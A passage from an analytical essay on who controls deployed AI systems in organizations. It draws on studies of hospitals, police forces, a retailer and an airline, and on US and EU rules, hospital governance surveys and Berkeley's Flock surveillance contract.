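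De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong, and researchers have mostly studied it in cockpits and medical diagnosis. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system after seeing it make mistakes, and it appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Encouraging staff to use their own judgment helps with automation bias but makes algorithm aversion worse.

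### What an override rate can't show

Organizations often have data on how frequently staff override a system, but a low rate has several possible explanations. The system may be good, the staff may be too hurried to check it, or they may fear the consequences of disagreeing. In an invented example, three hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations from an AI system, and the staff override 20 of them:

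| | Good system | Hurried staff | Punished staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Overrides that create an error | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Errors that reach patients | 8 | 116 | 80 |

The override rate is 2% in all three hospitals. In the first, staff rarely override the system because it is rarely wrong. In the second, they have no time to check, so their overrides are no better than random and patients would be better off without them. In the third, staff override the system only when they are certain, and they let 80 errors through.

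The hospital can tell the good system from the other two by counting the errors that reach patients. It can then tell hurried staff from punished staff by reviewing their overrides, because the hurried staff were right in 2 of 20 attempts and the punished staff were right every time. To learn how many more errors the punished staff could catch, the hospital could remove the penalty for a randomly chosen half of them and see whether errors fall.

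Real comparisons are harder because people rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. An inspector who skips a kitchen, for example, usually doesn't learn what he would have found there. Serious outcomes can also be too rare to measure easily. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared results at two emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert for sepsis in children. Among nearly 600,000 visits, there were 741 sepsis cases before the alert and 1,114 after it. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% of these cases to 4.7%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The average time until a patient received fluids fell by about 17 minutes, a statistically significant difference. A single hospital that wants to know whether its overrides help will probably have to rely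 on measures like time to treatment, and it will still need a comparison group to rule out other causes.

### Who takes the blame

A person with the right to override an automated system can be held responsible for its decisions even if they seldom change them. Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the report on repair work at Duke, calls this a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, even though that person had little control over the system.

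The nurse in the earlier example, who corrects one error in eight, is in this position. Her employer can say she was free to reject the other seven. The charge is that such a right mainly benefits the organization and the vendor, because it lets them blame one person for missing a fault in the system.

At the banks, Lee and colleagues found a related mismatch that they call accountability-authority asymmetry. One employee said of customers whose loans the system had rejected, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." She had not made the decisions, but she had to explain them and help the customers work out what to do next.

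Defenders of human oversight can reply that responsibility also gives people a reason to check. One of the lung radiologists said she didn't know any colleague who looked less closely because of AI, since "you're still responsible." De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less prone to automation bias when they had to answer for the result. An organization that relieved its staff of all responsibility might also stop asking for their judgment.

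Pan and colleagues try to keep that benefit without the unfairness by matching responsibility to control. Physicians would be responsible for their judgment of the individual patient, hospitals for testing and monitoring the tool and fitting it into daily work, and developers for its design and known limitations. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on someone enforcing the division, and a legal duty to keep a human in charge doesn't automatically enforce it.

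The charge is most convincing for the bank employees, who had almost no way to change a decision. It is least convincing for the child protection teams, who had information of their own and could ignore the score, and whose choices seem to have spared some children serious injury. The breast radiologists are a harder case because they controlled every diagnosis but, with more than 100 patients a day, could not examine each mark the tool made. A radiologist who misses a cancer the tool marked will have made a mistake that was much more likely because of the caseload someone else set.

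## Whether the technology or the organization decides who gains

Each of the four views has a case that fits it. Epic decided what counted as sepsis, Dutch intelligence officers chose what police managers saw, naviHealth's managers reportedly punished departures from a forecast, and physicians in Brussels could veto a new model. But these cases differ in both the technology and the organization, so they can't show which one produced the result. Studies that keep one of them roughly constant are more useful. The best known of these studies examines a machine that doesn't use AI.

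### Two hospitals with the same kind of scanner

*Technology as an occasion for structuring* (Barley, 1986) describes how two Massachusetts hospitals introduced CT scanners, which use X-rays to make cross-section images of the body. Barley studied the radiologists, who interpret the images, and the technologists, who run the machines, before the scanners arrived and for almost nine months afterwards. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells what happened at the hospitals, which Barley called Suburban and Urban.

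Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, plus two technologists who didn't. The technologists explained what they were doing, the radiologist often gave reasons for his preferences, and by the end of the third week they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through the unit. They knew less about the machine than the technologists, which made both sides uncomfortable. Technologists taught them without seeming to, and radiologists sometimes asked technologists what a scan showed or blamed them for equipment faults. To avoid these exchanges, the radiologists retreated to their office, and the technologists began making routine scanning decisions alone.

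At Urban, the radiologists started with more CT expertise than the technologists. One radiologist had CT experience from another hospital and another had kept up with the research, while all eight technologists came from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, sometimes reversed them, and took over the controls. Since the technologists couldn't see a rule behind the orders, they kept asking what to do. The radiologists concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn and tightened their control.

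After four weeks, Urban's radiologists stayed out of the scanning area to encourage the technologists to work independently. The technologists followed them to their office with questions, which the radiologists answered derisively, and two weeks later the radiologists returned to the scanning area. Technologists made an appreciable share of the decisions only after the four technologists whom the radiologists considered least competent had left the unit and inexperienced radiologists had started rotating in. Even then, the radiologists stayed involved in the scanning.

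The same staffing change therefore drove radiologists away at Suburban but led to more cooperation at Urban. Black and colleagues attribute the difference to the two groups' relative expertise. Whoever knows the scanner better answers the questions, and each exchange affects who learns more and who avoids the next conversation. They simulated this process and concluded that a hospital is likely to benefit fastest when neither group is much better than the other at operating the scanner. If they are right, a manager who decides which group to train first also influences who will have authority later.

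*Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010) disputes the statistical part of Barley's case. Barley had tracked the percentage of operating decisions that radiologists made and fitted straight lines to it. Hunter fitted curves instead, transformed the percentages, and allowed for fewer separate phases. In this analysis, the two departments did not differ in how fast they shifted decisions to technologists or in how many phases the shift took. That weakens the claim that the hospitals followed different paths and leaves more room for an effect of the scanner itself. The conversations Barley recorded still differed plainly between the hospitals, but a comparison of two hospitals can't settle much when the result depends on the choice of curve.

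### Who gained from computers in 42 American cities

In a larger comparison, *The interests served by technological reform*, Kraemer and Dutton (1979) used data from 1976 to study the governments of 42 American cities with more than 50,000 people. Investigators spent an average of three person-weeks on each city, then judged whose influence had changed because of computing.

Kraemer and Dutton tested five predictions about whom computers would strengthen: professional managers, technical experts such as planners who analyzed data, elected politicians, all of these groups together, or whoever already controlled the city government. They call the last prediction reinforcement politics.

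Planners and managers each gained influence in about 27% of the cities, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. City councils gained in 5% and lost in 20%. A gain for one kind of official did not make gains for the others in the same city more likely. Gains tended instead to follow the form of government, with mayors gaining in cities with a strong mayor and managers gaining in cities where the council appointed a professional manager. In larger, more decentralized cities, influence moved toward planners and departments, which probably already had more independence.

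Kraemer and Dutton concluded that reinforcement politics fitted the evidence best, though the shifts were usually small. They returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Computers and politics* (Danziger et al., 1982). In *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, Kling and Kraemer (1981) similarly concluded that local governments' computing seemed to widen the choices of top administrators more than those of the public.

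The investigators collected the evidence at one point in time, so some officials may have been powerful in 1976 because computers had already helped them. This is less of a problem for the comparison between forms of government, since a city is unlikely to have adopted a strong mayor because of its computers. The study also offers little evidence on two of the four views, because none of its five predictions concerned vendors or frontline staff, and Kraemer and Dutton explicitly left out shifts of influence between organizations.

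The reinforcement thesis also has exceptions. The technologists at Suburban and the Dutch intelligence officers both started in low positions and gained influence as the people above them withdrew from the details while keeping their formal authority. River's medical assistants also gained influence, but only in coalition with managers. The thesis may therefore predict who stays at the top of an organization better than it predicts who gains influence lower down.

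### Resistance as a response to lost power

People who expect to lose from a new system can also try to stop it. *Power, politics, and MIS implementation* (Markus, 1983) compares three explanations for resistance to management information systems: the people themselves, poor design, and the way a particular design interacts with the organization.

*Power and the Design and Implementation of Accounting and Control Systems* (Markus and Pfeffer, 1981) describes an accounting system that shows how the technology and the organization interact. A company's divisions had kept their own financial data and had considerable freedom in summarizing it, so their accountants could allow for unusual situations before headquarters saw a report. The new system put all the data in a single database controlled by corporate accountants, which Markus and Pfeffer say shifted a major amount of power to headquarters.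 A divisional accountant could therefore have good reason to oppose the system even after understanding it and finding it easy to use.

The explanations lead to different remedies. Training should reduce resistance that comes from people's habits or fears, and a redesign should help if the system is clumsy. If the cause is lost power, neither will do much unless the organization also changes what people stand to lose. Under this last explanation, an accountant who moved from a division to headquarters might well start defending the database. *Implementation Politics* (Markus, 1981) offers a useful test in its account of a production planning system that one company introduced in two plants of the same division, with both failure and success. Poor design alone would not easily explain that mixed result.

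### Similar crime predictions in Berlin and Amsterdam

The closest AI counterpart to Barley's study is a comparison of two police forces by Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021). *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, Université Laval's summary of their research, calls the two forces' systems highly similar. Both systems combined police records with public data to predict where crime was more likely.

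Berlin's system, KrimPro, divided the city into 4,500 squares of 400 by 400 meters and scored each one daily for the risk of burglary. A high-risk square kept that label for three days. Local police stations received the results as color-coded maps in PDF files. Their staff had no training in the system and saw it as a black box. They felt strong pressure to follow it, and the force monitored whether they did.

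Amsterdam's police used CAS, the crime map that Waardenburg studied. As in Berlin, the police wanted staff to use the system, but they did not monitor compliance, and they expected intelligence specialists to add their own knowledge before advising patrols. Meijer and colleagues call the Berlin pattern an "algorithmic cage" because it reinforced existing forms of control, and the Amsterdam pattern an "algorithmic colleague" because it strengthened professional judgment.

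This fits reinforcement politics well, but the researchers chose the two forces partly because their organizations differed, so the comparison shows that similar systems can have different effects but doesn't show how often they do. The systems also differed somewhat. CAS let users choose which crimes to display, which may itself have left more room for judgment.

### One team of developers and two projects

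In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers at Weave, a pseudonym for a large fashion company based in New York, from October 2019 to December 2023. The developers reported to the chief operating officer and could not order other departments to help them. Using much the same methods, they drew out experts' knowledge in one project and failed to in another, which allows a comparison within one organization.

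The successful project concerned allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to about 180 stores. There were only ten allocators, and they all reported to one head, who told them to make time for the developers. Allocation was their main task, nobody else had a say in it, and they all did it in much the same way. They also agreed that the sales forecasts were poor and often overrode them. The developers replaced the simple forecasting formula with a neural network but left the screen unchanged. The company ran a trial in 2021 and had given the tool to every allocator by early 2022.

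The other project was meant to improve staffing in the stores. The 180 store managers worked under 36 district managers, and no single person could arrange access to all of them. The developers chose nine store managers to interview and reached five. Scheduling was a small part of these managers' jobs, and they had little time for visitors. Three groups also disagreed about what a good schedule was:

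| Group | What it wanted from a schedule |
|---|---|
| Retail finance managers | Payroll within a set percentage of sales |
| District managers | Staff numbers that match the expected flow of customers |
| Store managers | Full hours for their most senior salespeople, to keep them motivated |

Finance already had a spreadsheet model that was supposed to limit hours. One store manager admitted entering a random number and adjusting it until the result met the target. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week, 17% more than the 1,814 the model allowed. The developers eventually built the tool finance wanted, mainly because finance had been the most involved. It was meant to help finance set payroll targets for each store. They tested it in 20 stores and found no effect on sales or costs. Store managers seemed to ignore it, and in November 2023 executives canceled the project.

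Narayanan and colleagues explain the different results by how clearly one group controlled the task, how central the task was to that group's job, and how similarly the group's members performed it. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed technically. Forecasting sales is a standard prediction problem with a long record of past results, whereas the quality of a schedule depends on whose goals are used to judge it.

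The store managers behaved much as Markus's theory predicts, since the tool would have given finance more control over their payroll. The theory fits the allocators less well. They willingly gave the developers what they knew but gained no power, and by the end of 2023 Weave employed about half as many of them. One had told the developers, "If you had perfect [sales forecasts], you wouldn't need us anymore", but he pointed out that they didn't have them. People resist a loss they can see coming, but the allocators apparently expected a better tool for their own use.

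### An airline that stopped its pricing system

*In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* examines a European airline where staff moved decisions to AI systems and then took some of those decisions back. It draws on 21 interviews in three departments, documents, and a week of observation. It distinguishes automation, in which the system takes over a task, from augmentation, in which people and the system share it.

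The researchers argue that two "logics", or shared ideas of what good work looks like, shaped this choice. One was based on accuracy, efficiency and consistent results, and the other on fairness, reputation and a good fit with the situation. Staff automated a task when the system satisfied the first logic and raised no concerns under the second. They kept people involved when they trusted the system's calculations but worried about its judgment.

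The sequence is clearest in the pricing department, which bought a system from another company and at first used it only for recommendations and alerts. On one route, the system kept recommending higher fares although a low-cost airline was selling cheaper tickets. Analysts followed the recommendations, and the planes still filled. After similar results elsewhere, the department automated pricing on comparable routes and wanted as little human intervention as possible.

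After a train accident left flying as the only way to travel in one region, demand jumped and an airline's pricing system raised fares, as its revenue goal required. The analysts halted the system and changed its rules because they thought the airline would be exploiting stranded passengers. The system had worked correctly by its own measure, so checking its forecasting accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

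In the cargo department, the system predicted room for 450 kilograms on a flight. A cautious manager sent only 350, but even that didn't fit. The system couldn't account for factors such as how skillfully the loaders stacked the cargo, so staff began comparing its predictions with actual loads and adding buffers. In the customer department, analysts produced customer groups that the marketing team couldn't interpret, so the analysts started asking marketers what they needed before building a model.

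All three departments ended up combining automation with human judgment, despite their different tools and tasks. This similarity suggests that the airline's values mattered, but it makes the study weak evidence that competing logics lead to different outcomes. The researchers also inferred both the logics and the levels of trust largely from the same interviews, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other.

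### Whether outside supply narrows the differences

Reinforcement politics depends on the people in control being able to shape a system to suit themselves, which is why Kraemer and Dutton describe computing as malleable. That was a reasonable assumption when organizations built or adapted much of their own software. It is weaker when one vendor supplies the same AI model to thousands of customers, can update it for all of them, and has trained it toward values that customers' prompts may not fully override. Organizations might then differ less than the cities did, because the same model gives them similar advice with similar limits.

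Weave may have been heading that way. After canceling the scheduling tool, its executives began looking for a ready-made one from a vendor. A purchased tool would come with the vendor's definition of a good schedule, which could spare the executives from settling the dispute among finance, district managers and store managers. Other retailers that bought the tool would start from the same definition. But store managers could ignore the vendor's tool too.

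Buying systems from outside suppliers probably makes the advice organizations receive more uniform, but does less to standardize who may reject it. Two police forces could receive the same map from the same company, and only one might punish officers for ignoring it. Barley's hospitals didn't build their scanners, yet relations between the two groups developed differently at each hospital. Scanners are an imperfect comparison, though, because they don't recommend a course of action. The airline bought its pricing system and could still halt it and change its rules, but it could adjust only what the vendor allowed.

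### A comparison that could decide

If researchers found that AI strengthened managers in every hospital, either the technology or the organizations could explain the result. Vendors may design their products for the managers who buy them, but managers may also have been in charge of all these hospitals already. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare organizations with different distributions of power, some using a vendor's model and others using one they control.

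Suppose managers dominate some hospitals and physicians dominate others. Researchers record who makes each decision about the system's settings and about a sample of cases, before adoption and a year later. They count the vendor's decisions too, since managers and physicians could both lose authority to it. The table gives invented changes in the managers' share of decisions, in percentage points, under three hypotheses:

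| Hypothesis | Managers dominate, vendor's model | Physicians dominate, vendor's model | Managers dominate, own model | Physicians dominate, own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology decides | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| The organization decides | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Outside supply narrows the differences | +2 | −2 | +10 | −10 |

The most informative figure is the gap between the two kinds of hospital. If the technology decides who gains, the gap is zero with either kind of model. If the organization decides, the gap is 20 points with both. If outside supply narrows the differences, the gap is 20 points among hospitals that control their own model and 4 points among those that use the vendor's model.

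Hospitals choose their systems, which complicates the comparison. For instance, those with powerful physicians might be more likely to insist on a model they control. A hospital group could reduce this problem by introducing the two kinds of model at its sites in random order. Researchers could also study vendor updates, because many customers receive the same change at about the same time. If they had already recorded who decided what at each site, they could see whether authority then moved in the same direction everywhere or toward whichever group had been stronger before. They would need dozens of sites, since with only two the answer could again depend on the choice of curve.

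## Whether laws, contracts and committees can reassign control

People who object to how an organization has divided authority over its AI can try to change the arrangement through rules. A hospital can set up a committee, a legislature can impose duties on vendors, employees can claim a say through their representatives, and a customer can negotiate its own contract. Each of these covers only some layers of configuration, and whoever controlled the other layers before keeps control of them.

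### Committees in American hospitals

A federal survey gives the best picture of how hospitals assign responsibility for AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that the American Hospital Association collected between April and September 2024. The association invited the chief executive of every hospital in the country to take part, and asked that whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, answer the questions. About 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for lower response rates among some kinds of hospital.

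In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their record system, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those users, 80% got at least some of it from their record vendor, 52% from another company, and 50% built some themselves. They also reported who was accountable for evaluating it:

| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Hospitals using it |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
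| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| The clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

These figures suggest that committees and department leaders have more say than IT staff, but they measure who is accountable for evaluating models, not who controls the settings. A committee can be accountable for a sepsis model's accuracy while an analyst decides which thresholds to propose and the vendor decides when to release a new version. The respondents were also usually heads of IT, who may have described the official arrangement rather than the one used in practice. Even they were sometimes unsure, with 15% answering "don't know" when asked whether the hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy and 21% when asked about bias.

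Many committees also don't examine every model their hospital uses. While 79% of the hospitals monitored or re-evaluated at least some models after launch, only 58% did so for all or most of them.

About three-quarters of the hospitals held more than one group accountable, and a quarter named four. Having several groups could strengthen or weaken control, depending on whether one can act alone. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, a committee understood one proposal in five, and the analyst's choice prevailed 72% of the time. Suppose a hospital has four such groups, which inform themselves independently. If any one of them can stop a proposal, the chance that at least one understands it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the analyst's choice prevails 37% of the time. If all four must understand the proposal and agree before they can intervene, the chance that all four understand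 it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the analyst's choice prevails 90% of the time. Real groups share members and documents, so the difference would be smaller. But a hospital that adds a second committee without saying which one can act alone may be giving its analysts more authority.

Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, lists powers that would give an oversight body real authority. The body would approve each tool's intended use, reassess the tool after material updates, and be able to restrict, pause or withdraw it. The hospital would keep its own record of which version was running instead of relying on the vendor's. Ngwu argues that governance works only when someone has both the information and the authority to act, which is close to Aghion and Tirole's view. The proposal comes from one physician and includes no data on whether hospitals that follow it do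 better. The physician representatives in Brussels already have something like one of these powers, since their feedback can lead the hospital to reject a new model.

### What record vendors have to disclose

A committee that evaluates a vendor's model needs to know how the vendor built it. Since January 2025, federal rules have required health record vendors to provide much of that information. The requirement comes from HTI-1, a rule issued by ONC (2024), the office that certifies health record software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

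When certified software offers a predictive tool, a rule requires the software's developer to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in validation, and its known risks. The developer must also manage the tool's risks and keep the information current. According to Healthcare Dive, the rule required access only for a limited set of identified users.

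These duties end on December 28, 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28. The final rule removes 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed, but still drops the AI disclosures. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the risk-management duties will also be removed.

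ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the disclosures were really for the hospital teams that buy AI and check its safety. Their reply is persuasive, because a description of the training data is much more useful to a committee deciding whether to switch on a model than to a nurse on a night shift. In 2018, such a description might have warned hospitals that Epic's first sepsis model had learned from billing codes.

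There is little evidence, though, that the disclosures shifted much authority while they were in force. They let customers see more of the training layer but not change it. A hospital that learned of a weakness could test the model or decline to use it. It could also press the vendor for a better one, but this was probably unrealistic for a small hospital.

From December 28, a hospital will be entitled to this information only if its contract says so. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase agreements, and again with every model update. Large health systems may well get these terms, but small hospitals have less bargaining power, so the change probably widens the gap between them.

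Medicare, the federal health insurance program, is one customer that did check. In six states it is testing AI-assisted prior authorization, in which a vendor reviews a treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and summarized by Nonalgorithmic, show that the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors in the first three months, for problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, which means the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The agency could make its demands because it had records of the vendors' work, but it did not announce the demands, and the EFF had to sue for the records that show them.

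### Duties under Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for both the company that supplies an AI system, which it calls the provider, and the organization that uses it, which it calls the deployer. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and for assigning or monitoring work, many medical devices, and some police tools that assess individuals. The Dutch police's CAS map scored places instead of people, so a system like it would probably fall outside that category.

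Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. These requirements come close to the conditions for an effective override, but the Act doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist and still give her more than 100 patients a day.

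Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and follow the provider's instructions for use, which gives those instructions legal force. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this provision does not give workers a right to refuse.

Article 25 limits how far a deployer can change a high-risk system before it becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. It becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a vendor has planned for alert thresholds between 10 and 40, a hospital can presumably choose 30 freely, but retraining the model toward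 a different definition of sepsis could make the hospital responsible for the technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment. A company can also become a provider by using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking applicants.

This rule is reasonable because someone has to answer for a system that its maker no longer recognizes. But it may also strengthen vendors, because the vendor decides how much variation to plan for, and a customer that wants more takes on costs that only a large organization can easily bear.

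None of this has been tested, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since July 27 had postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### California's rules for AI-written police reports

California's law on police reports, Senate Bill 524, is much narrower and has applied since January 1, 2026. Police who use AI to write any part of an official report must disclose this in the report and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm the facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also maintain an audit trail of who used the AI and which recordings the AI worked from. The vendor may use information from police only for the agency's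 purposes or under a court order.

Axon had publicly defended discarding Draft One's drafts, but it added an option to store them in response to new legislation, which mainly concerns logging. This is unusually clear evidence that a statute can shift control of a setting.

The department's administrators gained little from this law. In California, they can no longer leave draft storage off, so the decision has moved from the vendor and the police to the legislature. Defense lawyers may gain more, because they can ask to compare the AI's draft with the report the officer signed. The law doesn't regulate how the model turns a recording into a narrative or how much an officer has to edit. Outside California, draft storage stays off until an administrator turns it on, unless another law applies.

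### What employee representatives can block

German employees can elect a works council, which has a legal right to share in certain decisions. Under Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, these include the introduction and use of "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The courts read "designed to" broadly, so the section covers any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce one. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

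This gives employees a say over logging and over how managers use the logs. A works agreement could, for instance, forbid managers to use an AI system's records in performance reviews, which would rule out a target like the one STAT reported at naviHealth. It gives employees much less say over how a model is trained or what it recommends.

A January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg labor court exposed a gap in works councils' power over AI tools. An employer had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own private accounts, and had issued guidelines for its use. The works council asked the court to stop this until the council agreed, and the court refused. The employer could not see what employees did in those accounts, so in the court's view ChatGPT did not let the employer monitor them.

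The council would probably have had a stronger case if the company had bought accounts that recorded each employee's use. The right therefore depends on the employer having data about its staff. An employer that leaves employees to find their own tools does not meet that condition.

Most American workers have no comparable right and depend on what their union can negotiate, which may concern jobs more than system settings. In Berkeley, California, the police department proposed to pay for a package of surveillance technology partly by eliminating up to six sworn officer positions. The police union supported the cuts, according to the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026). The draft resolution contained no provision giving officers a role in configuring the technology.

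### The clauses in Berkeley's Flock agreement

The package came from Flock Safety, whose license plate readers Berkeley already used. The police wanted to add drones, fixed cameras and investigative software under one master agreement. The city had reason to read the agreement closely because its own audit in July 2025 had found that outside agencies used Flock's statewide search to query Berkeley's plate data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. Then, on February 24, 2026, Mountain View's council voted unanimously to end its Flock contract.

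Berkeley's civilian oversight board received the draft agreement less than 27 hours before it met to discuss it. In Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the board acknowledged that the agreement gave the city ownership of its data. Ownership did not settle who could configure the system, however, and the board asked for nine changes. Four council members proposed six of their own in Humbert, O’Keefe and colleagues (2026), in *Public Safety Technology*. The main points were:

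| Subject | Draft agreement | Change proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the system | Flock may make any upgrade it considers necessary to stay competitive | City's written consent before any change to who can access or share data |
| Reusing data | Flock may use anonymized data forever | That right ends with the contract |
| New owner | Flock may pass the contract to a buyer without asking | City's written consent |
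| Leaving | City must prove a material breach that Flock fails to fix within 30 days | City may leave on 30 days' notice |
| Unauthorized sharing | Penalty of $75,000 per violation | $150,000 per violation |
| Total liability | One year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per program | A higher limit for unauthorized access |

The upgrade clause matters most for configuration. The board calls it the contractual mechanism that let Flock turn on wider searches in Mountain View and elsewhere without telling the police. Even if a city has a strict policy on sharing, this clause lets the vendor change the software that carries out the policy.

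An ordinary ban on disclosure might not stop a vendor from giving other agencies access to footage. City of Berkeley's *Contract* (2025), a proposal for fixed cameras, would bar Flock from sharing footage with others "without the written consent of Customer". A vendor could argue that it shares nothing when it switches on a feature that lets other agencies search for themselves. The council members' version closes that loophole by covering any hardware or software change that alters the scope of access.

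Humbert and colleagues exempted routine maintenance, bug fixes and security patches that don't affect access. The exemption is sensible because a city that had to approve every patch would often run insecure software. But Flock would be the first to judge whether an update was routine, and the city would need its own tests to notice a mistake.

If the liability limit applies to penalties, raising the penalty from $75,000 to $150,000 would add little or nothing to what Flock could owe. The board therefore wanted penalties excluded from the limit, but the council members' six terms did not mention it.

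Other terms shifted authority within the city. The council members wanted to require a council vote for any later change to the agreement, which would take the power to make such changes away from city staff. The staff's draft resolution stated that the negotiated agreement would override Flock's standard terms, including any that users accept by clicking. Without such a clause, an employee who clicked through new terms might weaken the agreement the city's lawyers had negotiated.

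City staff reported that Flock had accepted every revision the City Attorney proposed, and Humbert and colleagues expected it to accept their terms too. But Berkeley was under pressure to sign. Flock offered a 10% discount on new products, worth more than $100,000, if the city signed by the end of March, a deadline later moved to July. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reports that the police said no other vendor met all their criteria. This made a threat to buy elsewhere less credible.

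On May 7, after 156 people spoke, the council voted eight to one not to go ahead with the full agreement. It voted five to four to extend the plate reader contract for 12 months at up to $200,000 and to order open bidding for the rest. Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) records that the proposed terms and a possible $290,000 penalty per violation became part of the negotiations over the extension. The council told staff to seek these terms but did not make the extension conditional on getting them. It also asked for the city's surveillance ordinance to include a clause on violations and termination, which would also apply to later vendors.

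### Whether the settings actually change

Rules like these may add paperwork without changing the settings. A state law and a stricter city policy already prohibited the sharing that took place in Mountain View. Eugene, Oregon, ordered a camera turned off, but according to Berkeley's board, Flock turned it back on. Eugene police learned of it from a member of the public. In both cities, the police had the formal authority to decide, but the vendor could operate the system without them.

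Oakland's experience also supports the objection. In December 2025 its council voted seven to one to approve a $2.25 million Flock contract, after what Berkeley's board describes as significant amendments. Eight months later nobody had signed it, according to a local journalist in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026). The police were still using the cameras, perhaps under an older arrangement with the state highway patrol. The amendments therefore protected nobody, and the police didn't get the extra cameras and services they had called necessary. The reason for the delay is unknown.

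Oakland also has a surveillance ordinance that requires an annual report. The report for 2025 disclosed about 638 million license plate captures and access by dozens of outside agencies. Residents learned a lot about the system, but the report itself didn't change who could search the data.

The objection is much weaker against California's police report law, because compliance is easy to check. A defense lawyer has a strong reason to ask whether the agency has the AI's first draft. Berkeley's proposed consent clause is harder to enforce, since the city must first discover that a setting has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city would detect one unauthorized change in ten. A penalty of $150,000 would then cost the vendor an average of $15,000 per change. Detecting five in ten would raise that to $75,000 under the same contract. Berkeley's board asked for audits of the access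 logs at least once a month, and these might deter unauthorized changes more than the larger penalty would.

A duty to name an accountable person is at the other extreme. The hospital survey suggests that nearly every hospital using predictive AI can already name someone, yet many don't check all or most of their models after launch. Europe's oversight duty could also produce named people without adequate checks if regulators accept a name and a training certificate as proof. It could work better if they ask how often the named person has stopped or changed something, and what happened next.

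Rules can also disappear. Hospitals lost the federal disclosures after about two years. A contract term lasts as long as the contract, but it protects only the customer that negotiated it, and that customer has to negotiate it again with the next vendor. Fresno, another California city, dropped Flock in November 2026, and privacy advocates there warned that its replacement could be just as "frightening" (Morano, 2026, *Fresno drops Flock*).

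## Whose values the deployed system serves

A law or contract can move one setting from the vendor to the customer, but the deployed system still combines choices that several parties made for their own reasons. The vendor's training gives a model some values, the deploying organization's settings add others, and the person handling the case adds more. Each party can choose only within the limits set by earlier choices. For example, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that language models prefer some information sources to others, even when a prompt tells them to avoid those preferences. An organization that writes such a prompt adds its own aim to the system, but the model's earlier preferences remain.

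### One discharge decision, layer by layer

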